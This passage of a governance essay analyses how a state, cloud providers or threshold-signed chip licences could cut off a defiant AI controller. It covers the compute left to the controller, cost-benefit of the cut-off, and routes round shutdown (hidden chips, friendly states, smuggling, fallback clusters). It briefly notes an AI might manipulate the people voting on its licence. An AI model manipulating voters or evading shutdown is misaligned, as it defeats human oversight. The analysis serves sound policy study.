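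In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and half to serve about a billion users. At that ratio, 50 units are enough to serve everyone. If only Cloud X acted, the controller could still serve every user and have ten units left for research, so the public might not notice the cut-off until new models stopped appearing. Anthropic used a smaller share of its compute to serve customers, with Epoch AI estimating that it spent 4.1 billion dollars on research compute in 2025 and 2.7 billion on running its models. With that split, the 40 units left after both clouds had acted would be enough to serve every customer.

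Training takes more. The largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key figures, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and in a large training run it might average 40 per cent of that. The time needed on 15 units is therefore

5 × 10^26 ÷ (261,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 4.8 million seconds, or about 55 days.

| Who acts | Units left | H100-equivalents | Users it could serve if research stopped | Days to repeat the Grok 4 run if all else stopped |
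|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 1.74 million | All | 8 |
| Cloud X | 60 | 1.05 million | All | 14 |
| Clouds X and Y | 40 | 0.70 million | 80% | 21 |
| State A | 15 | 0.26 million | 30% | 55 |

These figures are rough, because people were using more AI per head throughout 2025 and a training run spread over several sites would be slower than the table shows. Models newer than Grok 4, which dates from 2025, have probably taken more compute to train. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the strongest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would take the 15 units about nine months, and one 25 times the size would take nearly four years. After state A's cut-off, the controller could train one more good model but would soon fall behind its rivals.

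The controller could run its existing model for far longer. The eight-chip server that can run Kimi K3 is equivalent to around 20 H100s. Even if the controller's own model needed the equivalent of 50 H100s per copy, the 15 units could run more than 5,000 copies at once, and each copy can answer many people at the same time.

Those copies would also get cheaper to run. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the task. A controller without new chips would miss some of this saving, but probably not much. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30 per cent a year, so even a ninefold fall must come mostly from other sources, such as better software and smaller models. The controller's engineers could make some of those improvements themselves.

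### Where more compute could come from

State A's cut-off leaves 15 units only if the controller has no hidden chips and can't get new ones. The second site will already have a copy of the weights if it serves customers.

A controller might also threaten to publish the weights. Doing so would make it lose control of the model as well, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so publication would be a last resort. State A would still have to take the threat seriously, because no cut-off could undo publication.

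If state B is friendly to the controller, it can add to the 15 units, and it might do so with chips that no American supplier could withhold. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is roughly 77,000 H100-equivalents, or more than four of the controller's units, so one such site would raise the controller's total to 19.

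The controller could also look for another compute provider. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves at least 8 million H100-equivalents that they weren't using. Replacing the 60 rented units would take about an eighth of that. But other customers were already using most of those machines, and the price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. A removed controller would have to outbid lawful customers and find a provider willing to defy state A.

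Small stockpiles are harder to rule out. Gomes describes a smuggling network that moved at least 160 million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about 30,000 dollars each, that would be some 5,000 chips, or less than a third of one unit. That is far too few to train a leading model, but they could run about a hundred copies of one. The controller would still need a few loyal staff to operate the chips.

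### How long the Pentagon took to stop using Claude

Dependence on its AI may protect a controller better than hidden chips do. If hospitals, companies and the army all use the AI, a government that cuts it off faces pressure from all of them. After a partial cut-off, the controller can add to this pressure by choosing which customers lose service. For example, it could keep serving its paying business customers and drop the hospitals.

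The Pentagon discovered its dependence on Claude in January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, a software company that supplies the military, whether Claude had been used in the raid. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael took the question as a possible threat to the Pentagon's access. Claude was then the only AI model authorised for classified work, and Michael warned Hegseth that there was no alternative if it failed during an operation. In February a senior official said that dropping Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement", according to *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026).

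Scientific American reported that OpenAI, the new supplier, announced a deal for the classified networks on the same day as the blacklisting. Moving the work, however, took about seven months.

In March, a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times described the early stages. Some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir had used Claude to build parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to rebuild them. The head of another contractor thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some users stalled because they were still building things with Claude, and an official at one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

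The switch was quicker than that contractor had feared. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved months before, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August. It had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC story summarised by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT, but he had argued for dropping Anthropic and was unlikely to say that the replacement was worse.

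The Pentagon could choose from several rival suppliers and had a copy of Claude that Anthropic couldn't switch off. Most customers have no such copy, so if state A stopped the controller's machines, these customers would lose the service within minutes and have to manage without it while they switched suppliers.

### Why the June cut-off did less damage

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to comply with a US government order, customers lost both models the same day. The order didn't affect Anthropic's other models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also remained available. Most users could therefore switch to a slightly weaker model.

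The political reaction was much stronger. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that lost access, and Brussels had to negotiate with the White House to get it back, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Politicians and other prominent figures in several allied countries now described access to frontier AI as "critical infrastructure" (Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*). Access wasn't yet that critical in practice. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* notes that European governments hadn't yet built American models deeply into public administration or essential services, but warns that a cut-off would do more damage as they came to rely on them.

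Many of those governments then looked for alternatives, as Nolan (2026) describes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body in Paris, called in *Dependence Day?* for European states and companies to make mastering their digital dependencies a priority. Such alternatives could make a later removal easier, because a ministry that can run another model loses less when state A cuts the controller off, and so has less reason to object. They could also make removal harder, because every new data centre built outside state A's reach is another place the controller might go.

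### When is the threat worth carrying out?

Let *p* be the chance that a cut-off ends the defiance, *H* the harm avoided if it does, and *C* the cost of losing the service, with *H* and *C* measured in the same units. The cut-off is worth using only if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

The cost isn't multiplied by *p*, because users lose the service whether or not the controller gives in.

If *p* is 0.4 and *H* is 100, the expected benefit is 40, so the cut-off is worth using at a cost of 30 but not at 50. To justify a cost of 50, the chance of success would have to be above one half. The controller can make the same calculation. If it thinks the cost to state A is 50, it will expect state A to back down, and the threat won't deter it.

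Nobody can estimate *p* very confidently because no government has tried to remove an AI controller this way, but *p* should depend heavily on how many units the cut-off reaches. If Cloud X acted alone, the controller could still serve every user, so the chance of success might be only 0.05, and even a cost of 6 would be too high.

*C* depends largely on how long people have to manage without the service. Suppose each day until they have switched to something else adds 0.5 to *C*. *C* is then 30 if switching takes 60 days and 50 if it takes 100. At the 180 days that the Pentagon allowed itself, *C* would be 90, and state A would need to be more than 90 per cent sure of success.

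Growing reliance on AI can therefore make a cut-off too harmful to justify, even if it still works. If *C* starts at 20 and rises by half each year, it reaches 30 after one year and 45 after two. With the expected benefit still at 40, state A could justify the cut-off after one year but not after two. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends that countries build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development, before they need it. The paper focuses mainly on the risk that humans will lose control of AI, but the growing harm from an outage is another reason to build the switch early.

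The harm avoided, *H*, may grow as well, because a controller that everyone relies on can do more damage. If *H* and *C* grew at the same rate and *p* stayed the same, the balance wouldn't change. But a government is likely to give *C* more weight, because the outage would be certain and immediate while *H* is a disputed forecast. It will also care most about harm to its own people. If only a quarter of *H* would fall on state A, its expected benefit drops from 40 to 10, while its own hospitals and companies might bear most of *C*.

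A government might still accept a loss in one case to make its next threat more believable. That makes sense only if it expects to face other defiant controllers and its own users can withstand more than one outage.

### Keeping the hospitals running

A fallback service doesn't have to be as good as the original. If a published model on reserve chips could do 60 per cent of the work, the cost in the example would fall from 50 to 20, and the cut-off would become worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best published model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, though the gap may be different in medicine or law.

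Users have to connect the fallback to their own software and test it before a dispute begins, because those steps were the slow part for the Pentagon. Michael now says the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, no matter which company made it, and he wants several suppliers on the same terms.

It would be better still if someone other than the controller already ran the same model. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models. If Cloud X had a similar licence and a readable copy of the weights, it could close the controller's account and keep serving hospitals from some of the same 40 units. This would take just as many machines away from the controller, with very little loss to the public.

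State A could also begin with a partial cut-off, ordering cloud providers to stop the controller's training jobs but keep running the machines that answer users. Providers can probably tell training from inference. This might lower *C* from 50 to 5. Even if it also lowered *p* from 0.4 to 0.1, the expected benefit would be 10, which is more than *C*, so the order would be worth giving.

Starting with a mild measure, such as stopping the next training run, has two drawbacks. It warns the controller, who can copy the weights elsewhere before harsher measures follow. It also does nothing about harm from the model already running. If the controller were using its AI to break into other people's networks, the break-ins could continue.

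### Would a partial cut-off finish the controller anyway?

Arguably, a frontier developer couldn't survive for long on 40 units, let alone 15. Leading developers' needs grow each year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from 9 billion to 30 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026. A developer that can't add machines has to turn new customers away, and investors and staff may then follow those customers to its rivals.

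Falling behind for lack of new chips would make the controller's loss worse. After eighteen months without them, it would be at about 24 per cent of its original relative position with all 100 units, about 10 per cent with 40, and under 4 per cent with 15. If published models keep closing the gap at their present rate, within about seven months anyone could download one as good at hacking as the controller's model.

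This argument is convincing about the controller's business. A board that mainly wanted profits would probably settle once both clouds had acted, and perhaps sooner. The argument is much weaker against a controller that wants to keep its system running for another reason, such as avoiding prosecution or holding on to political power. Such a controller could give up most of its customers and still have more than 5,000 copies of its model. Few people who downloaded an equally good model could match that number.

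The controller also wouldn't need billions of dollars a quarter, because it would no longer be renting 60 units or trying to grow. Fifteen per cent of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts is about 285 megawatts, and that much electricity would cost about 200 million dollars a year at eight cents a kilowatt-hour. One per cent of the 65 billion dollars that Anthropic raised in May 2026 would pay for more than three years of it. Repairs and wages would add to the bill, but a controller with savings could afford them for a while.

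Even if the controller would collapse within months, state A might not be able to keep the machines off that long. If the outage causes losses of 0.5 a day, they cancel out the expected benefit of 40 after 80 days. A controller who can hold out for three months therefore has a good chance of outlasting a government whose hospitals have no substitute for the machines. If the hospitals can switch to a substitute within 60 days, the losses stop growing at 30, and state A can keep the machines off until the controller collapses.

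## Does holding the switch make someone the real removal holder?

If state A can keep the controller's machines off for months, it can also decide not to switch them off at all. The voting body's decision has no effect until state A or one of the companies acts on it, which suggests that the body isn't the removal holder, the party that can in practice bring about or block a removal. The argument has four steps:

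1. When a controller resists, the removal works only if someone with a lever uses it.
2. That person, company or state can refuse.
3. It can also use the lever when nobody has made a valid decision.
4. The formal body therefore only proposes removals, and the lever holder decides them.

### How far the argument holds

A resisted removal may not always need a physical lever. OpenAI's staff reversed a valid removal in 2023 by threatening to leave for Microsoft, and staff might also be able to force out a defiant controller by walking out. But a controller whose AI did most of the work could ignore a walkout.

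Lever holders can refuse a government demand. Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept working with Anthropic after Hegseth told the military's suppliers to stop. They risked little because his announcement had no legal force. Refusing a valid court order would have much worse consequences for them.

A state can use its leverage without a valid decision behind it more easily than a company can. In June 2026, the American government got two of Anthropic's models withdrawn with a secret letter on a doubtful legal basis. A cloud provider that cut off a paying customer on a whim would alarm all its other customers, and the largest would start looking for another provider.

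Even if lever holders can do all this, a formal decision may still change what they do. Suppose Cloud X and Cloud Y would each cut the controller off if the other did, but neither wants to lose the rent by acting alone, since the controller would keep most of its machines. Without a vote, each waits for the other. A vote that sets a date gives each a reason to expect the other to act, so the body that votes can bring about a removal without having any machines of its own.

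Something similar happened in Spain in February 1981, when about 200 civil guards stormed parliament and a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos was the army's formal commander but had no troops at hand. He phoned the regional commanders, then went on television in uniform to reject the coup, which collapsed the next day. Some commanders had probably been waiting to see what the others would do.

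### Why sheriffs don't decide lawsuits

The best objection to the argument is that people can enforce decisions without having the power to make them. Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed American constitution in 1788, wrote that the courts would have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and would need the executive to carry out their rulings. Sheriffs enforce those rulings, but judges still decide the lawsuits.

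A dispute in Kentucky shows how a court and willing deputies can stop them. In 2015 Kim Davis, an elected county clerk, refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. A federal judge ordered her to issue them and jailed her for five days when she still refused. Five of her six deputies agreed to issue the licences instead, and couples were getting them the morning after she was jailed.

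Davis had a legal duty to obey, and the judge could punish her for refusing. Her deputies also had to obey the court and could do her job, so she didn't have sole command of the office. The courts had published their reasons, so everyone could see that she was defying a ruling.

Enforcers do have more discretion than this suggests. In 1999 Jessica Gonzales repeatedly told the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, that her estranged husband had taken their three daughters in breach of a restraining order. The police did nothing for hours, and he killed the girls. Colorado law told officers to use every reasonable means to enforce restraining orders, but in 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that Gonzales had no constitutional right to have hers enforced. Police therefore have some say over which judgments take effect, but much less over prominent ones, where everyone can see a refusal and someone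 else can step in.

| What limits an enforcer | Cloud provider | Chip designer | Host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to obey | Yes, if its home or host state backs the decision | Yes, on the same condition | Only under a treaty or its own law |
| Divided command | Little, since each firm has one management | Little | Often, between courts, ministries and regions |
| Someone else can do the job | Police can enter its buildings | Hardly, since a rival can't make its chips | No, short of war |
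| Public reasons | Rarely | Rarely | Usually for court rulings, not always for orders |
| Punishment for refusal | Fines or jail for managers | The same | Lost trade and reputation |

A cloud provider under a court order is in much the same position as Davis. The police can find its managers, and if the managers refuse to comply, the state can send someone into the building. A chip designer has to obey too, but for now it can only withhold new chips and support.

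The objection is much weaker for a host state that receives a request from an international body. The International Criminal Court has judges but no police, so it relies on states to make arrests. It issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and 2010. In June 2015 he flew to South Africa, which had joined the court and whose own law required his arrest. A judge in Pretoria ordered the government to keep him in the country, but it let him fly home from a military air base. South African courts ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. In 2017 the international court also found against South Africa, but took no further action.

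South Africa had a legal duty, independent judges and a published ruling. But nobody else could make the arrest, and nobody punished the government for failing to make it. In the invented example, state A would be under even less pressure, since it has signed no treaty obliging it to carry out the vote.

### The doorkeeper who never shuts the door

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination explains why the voting body isn't independent even if State A can reply that it has carried out every valid removal so far, say three in a row.

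Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* compares three accounts of what makes a choice unfree. For Thomas Hobbes, something has to block the option the person wants. For Isaiah Berlin, it's enough that other people have closed off any option, even one the person would never have picked. Pettit thinks a choice is already unfree if someone else can close an option at will.

Berlin compared options to doors, and Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any of them but never does. People go wherever they like, but only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this standby control and considers anyone subject to it dominated, however kind the doorkeeper is.

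On this view, the voting body is under state A's standby control if A could have refused any of the three removals. The body may also have learned to propose only removals that A will accept. Pettit repeats Berlin's objection to accounts like Hobbes's, which is that they imply a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison. Similarly, if the body gave up on every removal that A disliked, every removal it proposed would go through, and a count of A's refusals would come to zero.

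Pettit's definition also explains why police officers are different, because it requires a dominator to be able to interfere at its own discretion. An officer can physically ignore a warrant, but duty, the risk of punishment and colleagues who could take over remove most of that discretion. These limits are weak for state A, so its physical power over the machines comes much closer to standby control.

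Some philosophers reject this account. *Freedom and Actual Interference* argues that only actual interference reduces freedom, and that a law can leave people freer overall if it prevents more interference than it causes. On this view, state A's unused switch doesn't reduce the voting body's freedom, and could do good if it discouraged controllers from defying votes. This may be right about how much harm the switch does, but it doesn't change who decides, because the voting body still needs state A's consent even if state A always gives it.

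### Armies that judged for themselves

Some armies have claimed a right to judge whether to obey. A Turkish law of 1961 gave the armed forces a duty to protect the republic. The generals cited it when they overthrew the government in 1980, dissolved parliament and banned the political parties. Parliament rewrote the clause in 2013. In Brazil, supporters of President Jair Bolsonaro argued that the constitution let the army settle disputes between the president, Congress and the courts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in 2024.

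An army that overrules a working court or parliament takes away people's ability to challenge the decision. Defenders of guardian armies can cite Portugal, where officers overthrew a dictatorship in April 1974 and the country held free elections a year later, but nobody could have voted that government out.

In June 2009, the Honduran army exiled President Manuel Zelaya after the Supreme Court had ordered it to arrest him. Zelaya was pressing ahead with a vote on rewriting the constitution, although the courts had forbidden it. Soldiers took him from his home at dawn and flew him to Costa Rica, even though the constitution forbids expelling a citizen. The army's chief lawyer later admitted that this was a crime, but said it had prevented bloodshed.

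A lever holder could change a removal in the same way. If the voting body asked Cloud X to transfer the controller's accounts to a successor, Cloud X might close them instead, or give them to someone it preferred.

Blind obedience would be dangerous too. Soldiers should refuse plainly criminal orders, and a cloud provider should ignore a forged removal notice. The usual compromise is for enforcers to check that an order is genuine and leave its merits to the court. This works when validity is easy to check, as in the hypothetical vote, where nobody disputes the count. But it works badly if the controller says the vote never took place, as Allen Wu said of the Arm China board meeting that replaced him. Whoever settled whether that meeting had happened was in effect choosing who would run the company.

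### Hubs and chokepoints

States used other people's networks as leverage long before the disputes over AI. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how. New users of a network tend to join where most others already are, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs to save money, but a government with power over one can spy on the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

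Farrell and Newman think a state needs two things to use a chokepoint: physical or legal power over the hub, and laws and institutions that let it use that power. By their account, the United States and its allies have both in international banking. With the internet, the United States can make companies hand over information but lacks the institutions to make them cut off other states.

The Pentagon's boycott of Anthropic fits this account well because no law let the government order the big cloud providers to drop a customer, even though they were on American territory.

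A lever holder may also obey a government other than its own. Farrell and Newman's main banking example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between about 11,000 financial institutions. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran and brought back sanctions that also applied to foreign companies. The European Union forbade its companies to comply with the sanctions, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks that November.

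Cloud X could face a similar choice. If it did most of its business in a larger state D, it might follow D's wishes even though its machines were in state A. State A could still send in its police, but it would have to be willing to use force against one of its own cloud providers.

### How Jon Postel moved the internet's address book

In 1998 Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, took operational control of part of the internet without asking the US government, which paid for it. His office coordinated internet names and addresses under a contract with the US Defense Department. When someone types a web address, their computer has to find the matching number, and the root servers provide the starting point for that search. The main root server, in Virginia, belonged to Network Solutions, a company that also worked under a government contract, and 12 others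 copied its list.

On 28 January Postel emailed the operators of several of those 12 and asked them to copy the list from a machine at his university instead. He redirected eight, according to the Internet Hall of Fame, or five, according to Tech Monitor. The operators trusted him and did as he asked. Internet users noticed nothing because the list stayed the same. In a message later reposted as *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked*, Postel called it a test of whether such a transfer would go smoothly.

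The change alarmed the people with formal authority. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) collects press quotations in which a Network Solutions spokesman asked who could authorise changes to the internet's infrastructure and a Commerce Department official complained that nobody had consulted the government. In the usual account, President Clinton's adviser Ira Magaziner told Postel to reverse the change and warned that he would never work on the internet again. Postel ended the test within about a week. Farrell and Newman report that the government also threatened him with criminal penalties over a bigger plan for a new global institution to regulate the internet with the help of a United Nations agency.

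The accounts don't all agree. According to Tech Monitor, Magaziner said Postel had been within his rights to run the test. In another message in the same thread, someone mentions a claim that the test was already over when Magaziner called.

If the usual account is right, the episode suggests that being able to move the machines doesn't give someone the final say. Postel could redirect the servers with an email, and the government had to ask him to put them back. He complied because it could threaten his career and his liberty. State A could put the same kind of pressure on Cloud X's managers. To find the removal holder, we therefore have to look past whoever operates the machines until we reach someone nobody else can compel.

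The episode is weaker evidence about a determined opponent, because Postel gave in quickly. Some of the root servers were abroad, and if he and their operators had refused, the government might have kept only the servers run by its own agencies and contractors. The internet could then have ended up with two rival address books.

Later that year the government gave the job to ICANN, a Californian non-profit. ICANN's contract with the Commerce Department gave the United States what Farrell and Newman call an "implicit veto", meant mainly to stop other governments from taking over. The US government let the contract expire in 2016.

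### Who do the lever holders answer to?

The managers of a cloud provider answer to its owners and to the law. At Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half of the shareholder votes, so two people could make the final decision on whether Google kept a controller running, unless a government stepped in. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI companies also have legal obligations to their creditors. None of this gives any say to the people abroad whom the decision would affect.

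Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls a similar fault "authority without consequence". Wang criticises AI developers that decide what their business customers may do with a model, and the paper promotes a scheme Wang devised for those customers. Wang wants whoever bears the consequences of an action to have the final say. Almost everyone would bear the consequences of leaving a powerful AI system in the wrong hands, so no single company or state meets that standard.

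An elected host state at least answers to its citizens. They can vote the government out, and its courts can overrule it, as a judge did when Anthropic challenged the Pentagon. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that explaining a decision provides accountability only if the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty. Elections and courts can correct or penalise a government, while a cloud provider's tenants can only complain or leave.

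Another argument for letting host states hold the lever is that a controller nobody could compel would dominate everyone who depended on its AI, and would answer to even fewer people than a government does. It is therefore better for an elected state to hold the lever than for nobody to hold it.

This case depends partly on which state is the host. China, the other major host, doesn't hold competitive national elections. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that governments regulate companies they depend on for their own operations, and sometimes for investment and tax. Such a government may protect a controller because it needs the AI, whatever its voters want.

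Other countries have a more basic objection, which is that their people have no vote in the United States, home to only about 4 per cent of the world's population. Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the June 2026 withdrawal the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. They note that Washington published no criteria for its order and at first made no exceptions for allies. A host state could handle removals the same way, protecting the controllers it found useful and removing the others.

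Pettit (2016) argues in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* that no people should be dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational company. That rules out unchecked power for state A, for Cloud X and, if it ever got its own switch, for the voting body. According to *The Domination of States* (2016), a reply to Pettit, whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, whether or not the state represents them. People living under a dictator could therefore object to state A's power too.

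These objections are weakest when state A carries out the result of a vote in which the other countries took part, and much stronger when it acts alone or blocks such a vote.

### A veto is not a power to remove

A party has a *veto* if it can make a removal fail whatever the others do, and a *power to remove* if it can make one succeed whatever the others do. One party can have both, but if one party has a power to remove, no other party can have a veto. For example, if state A can remove the controller by itself, Cloud X can't stop it and so has no veto.

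Suppose the controller gives up once it has lost more than 50 of its 100 units, and state A stays neutral, so nobody can reach the 25 units at the first site. The two clouds can take away 60 units together, Cloud X and state B can take away 55, and Cloud Y and state B only 35. Cloud X has a veto because every combination that works includes it, but it can't remove the controller alone because it can take away only 40 units.

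If state A gets involved, Cloud X loses its veto. State A can order both clouds to act and send police to the first site, which takes away 85 units. It can also guard the site and forbid the clouds to act, which leaves only the 15 units that state B can take. State A therefore has both a veto and a power to remove.

| Party | Has a veto? | Can remove the controller alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Voting body | Only in law, since a cut-off without its vote isn't a valid removal | No |
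| Cloud X | Yes, while state A stays neutral | No |
| Cloud Y | No | No |
| Chip designers | No | No, because they can't stop existing chips |
| State A | Yes | Yes |
| State B | No | No |

The answer changes if removal requires stopping every copy of the model, perhaps because the controller is using it to attack other people's networks. All 100 units must then be disabled, so neither state can remove the controller alone. State B's 15 units, which were irrelevant when disabling half was enough, now give it as strong a veto as state A's.

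Expiring licences would make the chip designer far more powerful. If all 100 units needed them, whoever had the signing key could stop the machines in both states without asking either government. The key holder could stop the controller but couldn't install a successor, and its own government could force it to keep issuing licences. An international body might want the key, but Ansari finds that the chip mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least developed.

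A veto is also much easier to use than a power to remove, and harder to challenge. The American government had to issue orders against Anthropic, which judges could strike down. Cloud X could block a removal by asking its lawyers for another opinion, and state A could block one by forbidding the clouds to act until it had finished a review. The voting body might never find out whether anyone in state A had decided to refuse.

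## Can the switch be tied to a legitimate decision?

State A's quiet refusal would matter less if whoever controls the machines had to cut them off after a valid removal vote and couldn't do so without one. Researchers have worked more on the hardware than on how to tie its use to a valid vote. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, says that an agreement needs rules, an institution to enforce them and technical mechanisms. It assesses only whether the mechanisms are feasible, leaving aside law, commerce and sovereignty.

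### Sharing the signing key

Today's AI chips don't require expiring licences, but if they did, whoever signed the renewals could stop the chips by refusing to sign. Several parties could share that power through a threshold signature. Each of *n* trustees makes a partial signature with a piece of the private key. Any *k* partial signatures combine into a valid signature, and fewer than *k* are useless. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) gives the example of a large purchase that employees must approve together. Different groups of employees can approve it, so no single employee can block it.

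Unlike a purchase, which needs signatures to go ahead, a removal needs people to withhold them. If renewal takes *k* of *n* signatures, the chips stop once *n* − *k* + 1 signers refuse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the FlexHEG design, puts the number needed to block a decision at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If renewal takes seven of nine signatures, for example, two refusals still leave enough signers to renew.

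The choice of *k* trades off the risk of blocking an ordinary renewal against the risk of renewing after the controller has been validly removed. Suppose each of nine signers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing an ordinary renewal and, after a valid removal, a 30 per cent chance of siding with the controller and signing anyway.

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals that stop the chips | Chance of a wrongful shutdown at each renewal | Chance that the controller gets its renewal after a valid removal |
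|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 0.09% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 61% | 0.002% |

With monthly renewals, a rule of seven would wrongly stop a controller's chips about once every year and a half, and a rule of six about once a decade. The calculation assumes that the signers decide independently, and on these invented figures six looks like a sensible compromise. Governments, however, tend to vote with their allies. If five of the nine signers belong to one alliance, a rule of five lets that alliance protect a controller it favours and stop anyone else's chips. Under a rule of seven, the alliance can no longer protect a controller alone, but any three signers can cause a shutdown.

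Signers can also disappear. If renewing a licence required seven of nine key pieces and a war or cyberattack destroyed three, every licensed chip in the world would stop at its next renewal, even though nobody had voted for it.

ICANN, the organisation that took over Jon Postel's work, already runs something similar for the internet's address book. It keeps a signing key at two guarded sites in the United States, and the signatures made with it expire, so people have to meet about every three months to make new ones. Seven volunteers from around the world are assigned to each site, and at least three must take part. In February 2020 a meeting started four days late because a safe wouldn't open. That April, with the pandemic preventing travel, the volunteers sent in their safe keys and took part by video, and ICANN made nine months' worth of signatures. This was a sensible precaution for the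 internet, but signing AI licences that far ahead would let a defiant controller keep operating for nine months without new ones.

The FlexHEG companion paper instead proposes that all the approving governments would have to sign any change to the rules, but a majority could extend the existing rules when they disagreed. No single government could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to renew the rules. This matters most if one government has secretly broken the locks on its own chips, because those would keep running while everyone else's stopped. With just three approvers, though, two could still join forces against the third.

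The paper also describes a fallback that would let small clusters of chips run without a current licence. A hospital could use this fallback to keep a modest system running, but a removed controller could use it too.

Shared keys could also let a captured group of signers renew the controller's licences without telling the others. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that anyone can prove a signature exists by showing it, but proving that nobody signed would probably take evidence from every device that contains the private key. One remedy is to lock each signer's key inside a device that numbers everything it signs. The paper leaves the details of such a system to further work.

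### From a vote to a licence

A valid signature proves that enough signers agreed, but not that anyone voted to keep the controller, because the signers can ignore the vote.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, try to close that gap by making the vote produce the licence. In their model, people affected by an AI agent contribute a special currency for or against letting it run. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 each count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who gives 36 counts for 36, so broad support can outweigh one rich opponent. If net support is high enough, the system issues a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. The vote repeats each period. An agent needs more net support to start than to keep running, and it gets no licence if support falls below the lower threshold.

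This is the closest published design to a switch tied to a decision, but it has only been worked out mathematically. Chandra and colleagues also exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm, where removal would matter most. They expect commercial developers to adopt the scheme mostly only if a regulator requires it. Their main unsolved problem is that the AI might manipulate the people voting on it, and a defiant controller whose system talks to a billion users every week would have many opportunities to try this.

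### General rules and particular orders

Petrie and colleagues distinguish rules that every chip enforces in the same way from discretionary powers that someone can use against a particular owner. A limit on the size of training runs is a general rule, which is hard to abuse because whoever writes it can't easily single out an enemy. Refusing to renew one company's licences is discretionary.

Removing a controller always means making a decision about one particular controller, and that decision depends on facts a chip can't observe. A chip can count its own calculations, but it can't detect whether a board meeting took place. A general rule could require every chip to have a current certificate naming its lawful controller, but whoever issued the certificates would then have the discretion. The rule would still be an improvement if the issuer had to follow the same published procedure for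 every company, because an unjustified refusal would stand out.

The arrangement that best protects against abuse would let a chip run with a licence from any one of several major states, so it would stop only if all of them refused. But state B alone could then keep a removed controller running. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave any such system by producing unlicensed ones.

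### Atomic plants in several countries

The idea of dividing up the sites is older than that of dividing up a key. In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a board led by David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its expert, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or control the materials and plants needed to make nuclear weapons.

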